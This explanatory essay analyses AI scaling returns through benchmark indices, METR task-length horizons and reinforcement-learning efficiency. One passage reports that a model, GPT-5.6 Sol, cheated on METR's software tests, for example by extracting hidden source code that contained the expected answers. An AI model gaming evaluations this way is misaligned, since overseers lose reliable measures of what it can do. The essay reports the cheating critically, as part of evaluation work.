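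A single index score also hides differences between models. Claude models do better than the index predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. The benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning and leave out much economically useful work.

### Do cheaper models catch up?

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach et al.) argues that if returns flatten for everyone, a developer with little money should eventually catch up with one that spends far more. The paper compares a "meek" developer that always spends $1,000 on training a model with a rich one that starts at the same sum and multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. For both, hardware gets 1.4 times cheaper and algorithms get 2.8 times more efficient each year, so the meek developer's effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year and the rich developer's 14-fold.

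After t years, the gap between their losses is:

gap = K·C0^(−κ) · (3.9^(−κt) − 14^(−κt))

Here C0 is the compute they both start with. The gap grows at first, then closes as both terms in the brackets shrink towards zero. With the paper's constants, it peaks at about 0.2 nats after a little over three years, then falls to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. With the smaller exponent from OpenAI's early scaling laws, the peak comes after about ten years.

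The rich developer could not sustain this growth in spending, because by the twentieth year it would be spending over $100 trillion on a single model. If its spending levelled off earlier, the gap in compute would stop growing and the models would still converge.

Gundlach and colleagues find the same rise and fall in the rich developer's lead when they convert loss into scores on MMLU, a 57-subject exam. The lead lasts longer if a task requires several correct answers in a row. The gap closes faster for people who only want to run a model, because the price of running a model of a given quality has been falling by a factor of at least nine each year.

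Their evidence from real models is mixed. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the best models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens have been closing in on the best models overall. But among models grouped by parameter count, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seems to be steady or widening.

Fogelson and colleagues, including all three who wrote the earlier paper, showed in 2026 that the conclusion depends on the measure. If a measure rises with compute but has a ceiling, the two developers' scores must eventually converge, because both approach the same limit. For a measure that grows smoothly without a ceiling, the scores converge only if it grows more slowly than log(log C).

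To see why, suppose the two developers' compute grows as a^t and b^t, with b larger than a. On a measure equal to log C, they reach t·log a and t·log b, so the gap widens every year. On a measure equal to log log C, the gap is constant at log(log b / log a). The gap closes only on a measure that grows even more slowly than log log C.

Nines are proportional to log C, so the gap between the developers grows on that measure. With the growth rates from *Meek Models*, the rich developer gains 0.086 more nines a year than the meek developer. After about twelve years, its model makes a tenth as many errors as the meek developer's. The gap in percentage points shrinks meanwhile, because benchmark scores of 99% and 99.9% differ by only 0.9 points even though one model fails ten times as often.

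The measure that matters depends on how the AI is used. Fogelson and colleagues point out that a cheap smartphone can now beat any human at chess, so more compute doesn't help someone who only wants to beat people. A company that runs millions of tasks without checking them would care a great deal about another nine of reliability, such as going from 99.9% to 99.99%.

R&D World, quoting Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025*, reports that during 2024 the gap between the leading American and Chinese models fell from 17.5 to 0.3 percentage points on MMLU, and from 31.6 to 3.7 on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Both tests have a ceiling, so we can't tell from these figures alone whether the gap in nines also shrank.

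AGI timelines depend less on a test's ceiling than on the compute needed to reach whatever level counts as AGI. A model could pass that level while its scores were flattening, or it could score 95% on every current test and still be too unreliable for long projects.

### Two projections of a stall

Lohn estimated how much better at programming a larger budget would make a model. He started from a curve that OpenAI published with GPT-4, based on 23 HumanEval problems from the third easiest of six difficulty levels. Assuming that GPT-4 cost $100 million to train, he converted compute into dollars and OpenAI's logarithmic measure into an ordinary pass rate:

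| Training budget | Lohn's pass rate | Formula from token errors |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 64% | 64% (starting point) |
| $100 million | 74% | 73% |
| $1 billion | about 80% | 80% |
| $1 trillion | just over 91% | 93% |

The last column starts from Lohn's first figure and applies the formula derived above with the Chinchilla exponent. The close match suggests that his curve is roughly what ordinary pre-training laws imply for a test with a ceiling, and so is not unusually pessimistic.

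Yet when Lohn wrote, the record on HumanEval was already 94.4%, set by a system that adapted GPT-4 for programming. GPT-4 by itself scored 67%. Lohn calculated that reaching 94.4% through scale alone would cost more than a quadrillion dollars. The comparison is not exact, because the record covers the whole benchmark and the curve covers only 23 of its problems, but the difference is too large for that to matter much. Lohn concluded that ingenuity can outperform large investments in scale.

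*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, 2025) makes a similar projection for MMLU-Pro. It treats a score of 90% as a stand-in for AGI and fits an S-curve to two models, Llama 3 70B at about 10^24 FLOP and a Claude 4.1 model at about 10^25. The curve reaches 90% at about 10^25 FLOP and levels off near 95%. A tenfold increase in compute is worth about 12 percentage points at 10^25 FLOP, about 3 at 10^26, and less than 1 beyond 10^27. Shukla concludes that scale alone is no longer the path to AGI.

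The projection is weak because Shukla uses 0.34 as the exponent for compute, when that is Chinchilla's exponent for parameters. The exponent for compute is about 0.155, well outside the essay's uncertainty range of 0.26 to 0.42. Going from 90% to 95% halves the error rate, which takes 5.6 times as much compute on Shukla's curve but about 90 times as much in the derivation from token errors. The essay's curve is therefore too optimistic up to 95%, where it stops.

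That ceiling is weak evidence about the limits of AI, because a test can run out of hard questions or contain wrong answers. The essay also gives no good reason to equate 90% on one exam with AGI. By that standard, AGI would require about 10^25 FLOP on the essay's own curve, which developers had already exceeded.

Scores across many benchmarks have kept rising. On Epoch's index, the top score rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is 17 points in 13 months, compared with 20 points in the 14 months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. MMLU-Pro scores could still have flattened as Shukla predicted, because the index also draws on harder tests.

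Both projections vary only the compute and hold the method fixed, but developers change the method too. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold each year, though their estimates range from no reduction to fiftyfold. A curve fitted to one generation of models soon underpredicts the performance of the next.

Extrapolating over time instead of compute avoids part of the problem, because the past trend already reflects new methods arriving at their usual rate, but it still missed a change in that rate. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line fitted to the frontier up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. Every model that set a new high after October 2024 was a reasoning model, such as o1.

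Over a longer period, they found that the frontier's pace roughly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 of their units a year. But their method for detecting such changes is unreliable. In simulations with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

These misses show that compute alone is a poor predictor of future scores while new methods keep arriving. They don't refute Lohn's estimate of how much compute alone would raise scores, since nobody has trained a trillion-dollar model with the methods of 2023. A worst case for timelines has to assume that progress in methods slows as well, which would make curves like Lohn's much more relevant.

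## The length of tasks AI can complete

Unlike Epoch's index, human working time has a natural unit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced a measure based on it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. If the horizon grows logarithmically with compute, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of minutes. If it follows a power law, each tenfold increase multiplies the horizon by the same factor.

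### How METR measures a time horizon

For most of 2026, METR's suite had 228 tasks, which take people between one second and more than 20 hours. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. If METR has no time from a successful attempt at a task, a researcher estimates one.

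Each model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a human, and h is the 50% horizon. The constant β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h·(1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter than h. Ho and colleagues used the same S-curve for benchmarks, with the logarithm of h as the model's capability and the logarithm of t as the task's difficulty. But METR bases difficulty on human completion times, while Ho and colleagues inferred it from the models' scores.

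The horizon measures a task's length by how long it takes people, and METR (2026) has tried to correct the misreading that it is how long a model can work on its own. Models usually finish much faster than people do. The even chance of success at a model's horizon is an average across tasks, and the chance on each task can be very different. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

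### The series since GPT-4

The horizons below are rounded values from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). Lee took them from METR's chart in April 2026. The last column is calculated from these values.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Minutes added per month since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 1.7 |
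| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 90 |

These values include a correction from March, when METR removed a penalty that had made its fitted curves too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR's January 2026 estimates, made before the correction, were 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

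The table stops at Claude Opus 4.6 because later values are much less reliable. Even for that model, METR's confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. The next record, 16 hours or more, came from an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* (2026). METR's page of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

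Cheating has also made horizons harder to measure. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model it had evaluated in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its estimated horizon ranges from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours depending on how METR treats cheating attempts, and METR considers none of these estimates reliable.

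In November 2026, METR published a new version with much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe it in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment.

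### Testing for logarithmic returns

If horizons were logarithmic in effective compute, steady exponential growth in effective compute would add the same number of minutes each year. In the table, the monthly gain instead rose about fiftyfold between the first interval and the last. If the gain had stayed at 1.7 minutes a month, the horizon in February 2026 would have been just over an hour. Even the low end of METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is nearly five times that.

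This test assumes that effective compute grew steadily, but a moderate acceleration could not make a logarithmic relationship fit the data. Ord cites estimates that effective compute grew about twelvefold a year. It would then have grown by 1.9 orders of magnitude between GPT-4 and o1, while the time horizon grew by 36 minutes, or about 19 minutes for each tenfold increase in compute. If each tenfold increase had kept adding 19 minutes, the nine hours gained between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 would have required effective compute to grow by a factor of 10^28 in six months. If Claude Opus 4.6's true horizon were only five hours, the factor would still be more than a million.

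The test also makes the less secure assumption that METR's times for the longest tasks are roughly right. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more. In a March 2026 review of its method, METR calculated that 80% of its researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four of a task's true length. The tasks with the longest estimates are probably shorter than they appear, because overestimated tasks are more likely to end up in that group. Correcting for this might cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25–40%, though METR is very unsure of the figure.

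The choice of tasks matters at least as much. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public lowers its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, largely because the model did very well on a few public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. A forum post, *How to game the METR plot*, objects that only 14 tasks in the original suite took between one and four hours, the range that covered the leading models in 2025. This is a good reason to distrust small differences between models, but not to accept the logarithmic hypothesis, because METR's lowest alternative estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which excludes public tasks and adjusts for errors in task length, is still over five hours.

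The result holds for horizons measured in minutes, which are a less arbitrary unit than Elo points because employers pay for people's time. METR counts only coherent pieces of work, so a thousand separate one-hour problems are still one-hour tasks. Many people or copies of a model could do them at the same time.

Ruling out a logarithm doesn't establish a power law, because the cube of a logarithm also grows more slowly than any power of compute. If effective compute grew steadily, a horizon that followed the cube of a logarithm would add more minutes each year but take longer and longer to double. In METR's January estimates, the doubling time instead gets shorter, from 196 days since 2019 to 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The figure since 2024 depends heavily on the models near the top of the suite, so it is less certain that doubling has sped up than that it hasn't slowed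 down.

### Models from the same family

The trend over time can't separate compute from everything else that developers changed. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tried to isolate its effect. Their model makes the horizon Y a function of effective training compute, A·C, where C is training compute and A is the quality of algorithms. It also assumes that compute for experiments, and not researchers' labour, limits how fast algorithms improve. If horizons and compute both grow at constant rates, the function must be a power law:

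log Y = α + γ·log A + γ·log C

Here α is a constant and γ is the exponent. A stays fixed within a family of models built with the same algorithms, so the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. A second family should have the same slope, even if its algorithms are better.

Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of several sizes trained in nearly the same way, and across both families training compute varies by a factor of about 10,000. For Llama, the researchers measured time horizons by running METR's tasks themselves, less carefully than METR normally would. They estimated the other horizons from benchmark scores, using a method from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) that needs less detailed data than METR's usual one. They dropped the smallest Qwen model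 from one benchmark because models of about that size scored little better than chance on it.

This gave them 30 data points. They let each combination of model family and benchmark have its own starting level, but required all to share one slope. That slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation in the logarithm of the horizon.

The largest models fell below the line, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which gave the larger models less data per parameter. Whitfill and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to estimate each model's loss, then calculated the least compute that could have reached it. With this adjusted compute, R² rose to 0.949. The estimated exponent is about 0.454, so ten times the compute multiplies the horizon by 2.8, and doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times as much compute. The compute needed therefore grows polynomially, in proportion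 to task length raised to the power of 2.2.

But a high R² is weak evidence about the shape of the curve over so short a range. The largest Llama model has 405 billion parameters and the smallest 8 billion, so training them on the same text took about 50 times as much compute for the largest. With an exponent of 0.454, its horizon would be six times as long. If the horizons of the three Llama models instead rose sixfold along an exact logarithmic curve, a straight line on logarithmic axes would still explain about 96% of the variation, more than Whitfill and colleagues observed.

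Whitfill and colleagues also fitted a formula that lets the exponent change as compute grows. This raised R² to 0.972, cutting the unexplained variation by nearly half, and the exponent fell with scale. If the exponent falls in this way, the horizon approaches a ceiling, so returns are bounded as well as sub-polynomial. There are too few data to show that this ceiling exists. They call their evidence limited because the data come from only two families and show some sign of levelling off.

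The family test is therefore more useful for estimating the exponent than for distinguishing a power law from slower growth. The main evidence against logarithmic returns is the trend over time, which covers a much larger range of horizons.

### Compute, algorithms and longer reasoning

A forum post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, compares METR's time horizons with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute across models from different developers. Ten times the compute went with a horizon about five times as long, a fitted exponent of 0.694. The fit is loose, with an R² of 0.73. Using only four GPT models makes the fit much tighter and lowers the exponent to 0.509, but four points are too few to support a firm conclusion.

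As the post acknowledges, later models also had better algorithms. Qwen2 72B took about as much compute to train as GPT-3.5 but can do much longer tasks. Horizons even correlated more closely with release dates than with compute. A regression like this doesn't separate the effect of compute from the effects of whatever improved alongside it, so 0.7 is probably too high for compute alone.

Whitfill and colleagues' exponent gives a rough split of the growth in horizons between algorithms and compute. They calculate from METR's trend that better algorithms multiplied effective compute by about 3.5 each year, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 37. With an exponent of 0.454, that would multiply horizons by 1.8 a year, and fourfold annual growth in training compute would multiply them by another 1.9. Together, the two give growth of 3.3 times a year, which matches METR's original doubling time of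 seven months. The estimate for algorithms comes from that same trend, so the match is not independent confirmation. The calculation does show that compute need not have caused much more than half of the growth.

Epoch's index provides another rough check. Ho and colleagues estimate that ten times the compute adds about 9 points, and when Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon. Ten times the compute would then multiply the horizon by 2^(9/5), or about 3.5, which means the horizon would grow as compute to the power of 0.54. That is close to the other estimates, though it too relies on Llama models.

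Developers have also let models use far more compute on each task. Ord estimates in *The Scaling Series* that over seven years, parameter counts grew 4,000-fold and the number of tokens generated per task grew about 100,000-fold. If every parameter was used for every token, inference compute per task grew up to 400 million-fold. Horizons grew a few thousand-fold, from a few seconds to a few hours. Some of that growth therefore came from larger inference budgets, which also raise the cost of running agents on long tasks.

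This makes the trend over time weaker evidence about training compute. If developers can no longer expand inference budgets as quickly, horizons could grow more slowly even if returns to training stay the same. The family test largely avoids this problem because none of its models had the long reasoning of o1 and its successors. For the same reason, its exponent may not apply to current models. Some readers of the forum post noted that reasoning models already lay above the line through earlier GPT models, and expected the slope to change as reinforcement learning took up more of the training budget.

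### Why fewer errors allow longer tasks

A simple calculation shows how horizons could follow a power law while accuracy on each step barely seems to improve. Fogelson and colleagues take it from work by Sinha and colleagues. As in the derivation of the benchmark S-curve, the model must get all n steps of a task right, and each has an independent chance ε of going wrong. The longest task it completes with probability q has:

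n = ln q / ln(1 − ε) ≈ −ln q / ε

At a success rate of 50%, −ln q is 0.69, so a model that gets 1% of steps wrong can manage tasks of 69 steps. Cutting the error rate to 0.5% doubles that to 138 steps, and cutting it to 0.1% allows 693. If each step takes a person five minutes, raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% extends the horizon from under six hours to about 58 hours.

If the error per step falls with compute as C^(−κ), the feasible number of steps rises as a power law, C^κ. But the usual exponent for loss is too small to match the measured horizons. With the original Chinchilla value of 0.154, ten times the compute would multiply the horizon by only 1.4, compared with 2.8 in the family test. Errors that ruin a task may fall faster than average loss, which could explain the difference. The paper that introduced time horizons attributes much of the progress to greater reliability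 and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. A mistake the model notices and repairs no longer counts as a failed step.

If a model can catch and correct enough of its errors, a minimum error rate doesn't limit the length of the tasks it can complete. By this calculation, an error rate that never fell below 0.1% would limit the horizon to about 693 steps if no errors were corrected. But METR's review cites research suggesting that people fail 0.5–1% of trivial tasks, and people still finish projects with thousands of steps because they check their work.

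Ord's essay on the half-life of AI agents makes a similar argument with minutes in place of steps. If a model has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time, its chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/h), where h is its 50% horizon. This predicts an 80% horizon of 0.32h and a 99% horizon of 0.0145h. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would be 80% reliable on tasks of about four hours, but 99% reliable only on tasks of about ten minutes. Ord found that this formula fitted METR's original data well, and suggested that long tasks contain many subtasks, any of which can cause the whole task to fail. He left open whether the formula holds for other kinds of work.

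More recent data suggest that the failure rate declines as a task goes on. Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for survival times that lets the rate rise or fall:

p = e^(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant when k = 1 and declines over time when k is below 1. In its review, METR fits the same curve to Claude Opus 4.6 and, after allowing for errors in task length, finds a 50% horizon of 6 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 14 minutes. With a constant failure rate and the same 50% horizon, the 80% horizon would have been about 2 hours 12 minutes. The two horizons imply that k is about 0.66, so the model's failure rate eight hours into a task would be about half its rate after one hour. The Weibull curve and METR's standard curve predict results on unseen tasks about equally well, so the evidence is not conclusive.

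The failure rate can decline even if models don't get more reliable as they work. GPT-5 always succeeded on some tasks of a given length and always failed on others. When tasks differ this much, a model fails early on the ones it can't do, and the average failure rate falls among those that remain. Much of the difficulty may therefore depend on the kind of task rather than its length, which fits poorly with the idea that failures come from independent slips.

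If k is below 1, reducing errors lengthens the horizon even more than in the step calculation. With k at 0.66, halving the failure rate at every point would multiply the horizon by 2^(1/0.66), or about 2.9. Combined with the Chinchilla exponent, this would make the horizon grow as compute to the power of about 0.23, still only half the exponent Whitfill and colleagues measured.

### Tidy tasks

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. Jobs are rarely like this. As Lee notes, goals change during a project, people depend on one another's work, and colleagues may disagree about whether a job was done well. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when reviewers judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. METR also times people who are new to each problem, so a two-hour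 task is closer to what a new hire would do in two hours than to what someone who knows the project would.

Outside software, METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. If horizons on messy work are only shorter by a constant factor, the exponent stays the same. Even so, with an exponent of 0.454, making up for a horizon 100 times shorter takes about 25,000 times as much effective compute.

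The exponent for such work could also be lower. Reinforcement learning is easiest to use where a program can check the answer, so the methods behind recent gains may help less elsewhere. For its November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. These results show that models are behind on work that needs judgment, but not how quickly more compute would help them catch up. Neither the family test nor the forum regression covers such work.

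## Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

The models with the longest time horizons reason at length before they answer. Developers train them to do this by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from whether it succeeded. Besides pre-training, compute can therefore go into more reinforcement learning or into longer reasoning each time someone uses the model. Ord argues that returns to reinforcement learning are so poor that most further gains will have to come from longer reasoning, which costs money with every use.

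### At most one bit per attempt

This kind of training works best on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a known answer or code that must pass tests. In GRPO, a widely used method, the model attempts each problem several times. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and the model gets 4 of 16 attempts right. The average score is 0.25, so right attempts are 0.75 above it and wrong ones are 0.25 below. The training program makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to these differences. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

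Ord compares this with pre-training in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. In pre-training, the model learns from every token of text. Picking one token out of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, and Ord estimates that a well-trained model still gets about 3 bits from each token. That agrees with the measured losses of about 2 nats, or 2.9 bits.

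In reinforcement learning, grading an attempt as right or wrong provides at most one bit of information, however long the attempt was. It provides a full bit on average only when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 99%, the average falls to 0.08 bits, which could make the last steps towards high reliability especially slow. Ord assumes that a typical attempt by models of o1's generation is 10,000 tokens long, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token, or about 30,000 times less than pre-training. For agents working on tasks of an hour or more, he guesses a million tokens per attempt, which increases the gap to a factor of about 3 million.

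These figures probably overstate pre-training's advantage. Most of the 3 bits per token are irreducible loss, which the model cannot learn from. Under the compute-only Chinchilla formula, the reducible loss at GPT-4's compute is about 0.13 nats, or 0.19 bits. Counting only the reducible loss shrinks the gap by a factor of about 15, but the gap is still in the thousands.

Ord also warns that his numbers are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that some bits are more useful than others. For example, knowing whether a proof worked is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a website. Graded scores for partial success could supply more than one bit per attempt.

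An experiment at Meta shows that a model can improve substantially by learning very few bits. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze a model with about 7.6 billion parameters and used reinforcement learning to train just 13 added numbers, which take up 26 bytes. The model's score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 numbers on worked solutions instead raised the score only to 83%. In a second experiment with harder problems, training 13 numbers raised the average score on six benchmarks from 40% to 50%, while training every parameter raised it to 55%.

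A shortage of information therefore doesn't prevent large gains. But if 26 bytes can produce most of the improvement, the model must already have learned nearly all of the necessary skill in pre-training. Morris and colleagues also note that this family of models may have seen similar problems in pre-training. The experiment doesn't show that so little information could teach a model something new.

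The shortage of information per FLOP also does not explain slow returns by itself. If reinforcement learning always supplied a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP, its curve on a logarithmic chart would lie four orders of magnitude to the right but have the same slope. The slope falls only if the shortage gets worse during training, which can happen as chains of reasoning lengthen. If their length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows as the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many steps. If performance rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, this halves the slope.

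### Ord's estimate from OpenAI's charts

OpenAI's chart for o1 plots accuracy on AIME, a math competition for high-school students, against reinforcement learning compute in one panel and inference compute in the other. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Ord reads each horizontal axis as covering a factor of about 100. Over that range, accuracy rises from about 20% to 80% with more inference, and from about 33% to 66% with more reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning line is about half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% would take twice as many orders of magnitude of compute, a factor of 10,000 instead of 100. Without rounding the ratio of the slopes to one half, these percentages give a factor of about 4,000.

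A chart from the launch of o3, o1's successor, covers a wider range. Accuracy on another version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning compute increased 10,000-fold. At that slope, the 60-point gain takes about 7,000 times the compute, so the two charts agree fairly well.

Ord also compares finished models. OpenAI gave o3 about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o3 reaches the same scores with about a third of the tokens. On two other benchmarks, GPT-5 needs about a third as many tokens as o3. This would fit the same rule if OpenAI had again used ten times as much reinforcement learning, but nobody outside the company knows whether it did. Newer models may also have benefited from other improvements, in which case reinforcement learning contributed less than these comparisons suggest.

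The gap between the two kinds of scaling remains when accuracy is measured in odds instead of percentage points. The inference gain, from 20% to 80%, multiplies the odds of a right answer by 16, and the reinforcement learning gain, from 33% to 66%, multiplies them by about 4. If these are power laws, the odds grow as inference compute to the power of 0.6 and as reinforcement learning compute to the power of 0.3. Doubling the odds takes about 3 times as much inference compute or 10 times as much reinforcement learning compute. The charts are therefore compatible with power-law returns, although the exponent for reinforcement learning is small.

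### From 10,000-fold to a million-fold

To compare reinforcement learning with pre-training, Ord chains together three exchange rates:

- Each jump from one GPT model to the next took about 100 times as much pre-training compute. The compute figures are reasonable estimates, but the size of a "jump" in ability is a matter of impression.
- A 100-fold increase in training is worth a 1,000-fold increase in inference. Ord takes this from Jones's experiments with Hex and from a 2023 analysis by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson at Epoch AI. Applying it to models that reason in text is a guess.
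- A 1,000-fold increase in inference is worth a million-fold increase in reinforcement learning. This assumes that the ratio from the AIME charts holds over a wider range and for abilities in general, which is also a guess.

One GPT-sized jump would therefore take a million times as much reinforcement learning. Ord calls this figure an educated guess, and it is very sensitive to the exchange rates because errors in them change the exponent. If 100 times more training were worth only 100 times more inference, and reinforcement learning needed 1.5 times as many orders of magnitude as inference instead of twice as many, the figure would fall from a million to a thousand.

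Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, points out that reinforcement learning lets models do tasks that they could not have done before with any amount of inference. For those tasks, there may be no exchange rate between the two.

### Why the early gains were nearly free

Ord argues that reinforcement learning could improve models so much in 2024 and 2025, even with returns this poor, because it started from almost no compute. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used only 3.75% as much compute on reinforcement learning for its model R1-Zero as on pre-training. The table sets pre-training compute at 1 and shows how each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute changes the total.

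| Reinforcement learning compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

A developer can multiply reinforcement learning by ten and less than double the total training cost, as long as reinforcement learning still costs no more than pre-training afterwards. Beyond that point, the total rises almost in proportion to reinforcement learning. A chart from xAI suggests that its model Grok 4 had reached that point by July 2025. Ord thought in November 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind, and that another 10-fold or 100-fold increase might bring one or two more jumps in reasoning before the cheap gains ended. A million-fold increase over Grok 4 would mean replacing each of the 200,000 chips in its data centre with five data centres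 of the same size.

But developers could scale reinforcement learning and pre-training together. By Ord's estimates, reinforcement learning needs three times as many orders of magnitude of extra compute as pre-training for the same gain. If the gains from the two simply add up, it is best to use about a quarter of a fixed compute budget for reinforcement learning. Increasing both by a factor of about 32 would then produce a GPT-sized jump, compared with a factor of 100 for pre-training alone. The million-fold figure for reinforcement learning applies only if developers can't usefully scale pre-training any further.

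Ord believes pre-training has stalled. He points out that GPT-4.5 was quickly retired, though it had about ten times as much pre-training as GPT-4. One retired product is weak evidence, since a model can be better and still cost too much to run. His estimate is therefore most worrying when combined with another limit, such as a shortage of good text.

The leading models kept improving on Epoch's index at about the same pace in the year after Ord's estimate. That doesn't refute him, because he expected some gains that required little compute to remain. Developers publish too little about the compute behind recent models to tell whether the improvement came from those gains, more pre-training or better methods.

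### Epoch's reply and the effect of better methods

Epoch AI accepts that reinforcement learning helps mainly by letting models make good use of longer outputs. It is less convinced by the 10,000-fold figure, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, Ord was reading slopes from a few points, and such slopes often depend on details that outsiders can't see. The November 2025 version of Ord's essay includes the chart with relative numbers on the axes, which confirms the factor of 100, but the data are still few and come from one company.

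The more important objection is that the slope depends on the training method. Epoch cites experiments in which a newer recipe, ScaleRL, had more than twice the slope of GRPO. By Ord's arithmetic, if the slope doubled, going from 20% to 80% would take 100 times as much compute instead of 10,000 times. Epoch also says that OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a tiny part of the training cost. Better and more varied training problems have probably also helped since then.

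Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, ran the experiments that Epoch cites. They used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. Each run made repeated passes over about 53,000 mathematics problems, with 1,000 held back for testing. They fitted the pass rate R with an S-curve:

R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

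C is compute in GPU-hours, R0 is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the pass rate over the next 50,000 and put the ceiling at 64.5%.

Well past the midpoint, the gap to the ceiling shrinks as C^(−B). B was about 1.7, so each halving of the gap takes only about 1.5 times as much compute, whereas pre-training needs at least 49 times as much to halve its reducible loss. Reinforcement learning in these runs therefore approaches its limit quickly, after which more of the same training adds almost nothing.

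Several changes raised the ceiling. In one comparison, computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 52% to 61%. Allowing longer chains of reasoning slowed learning at first but raised the ceiling, as did using larger batches of problems. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and passed the smaller model's best results with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. The curves describe a fixed model learning from a fixed set of problems, so they can't show where returns level off for a developer that keeps enlarging the model and adding harder problems.

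The S-curve may not be the right shape either. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared it with a straight line against the logarithm of compute. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model in separate runs, one on mathematics alone and one on mathematics and code. They fitted both formulas to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Up to step 200, both formulas explained over 99% of the variation on average. After that, the mathematics-only run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Predictions were much less reliable for coding and planning tests than for mathematics.

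Cheng and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified model of the training, both formulas are good approximations over a short range. A straight line on a developer's chart is therefore no evidence that the gains will continue. Cheng and colleagues cite such a chart from Meta, which reported that the training scores of its Muse Spark model rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps.

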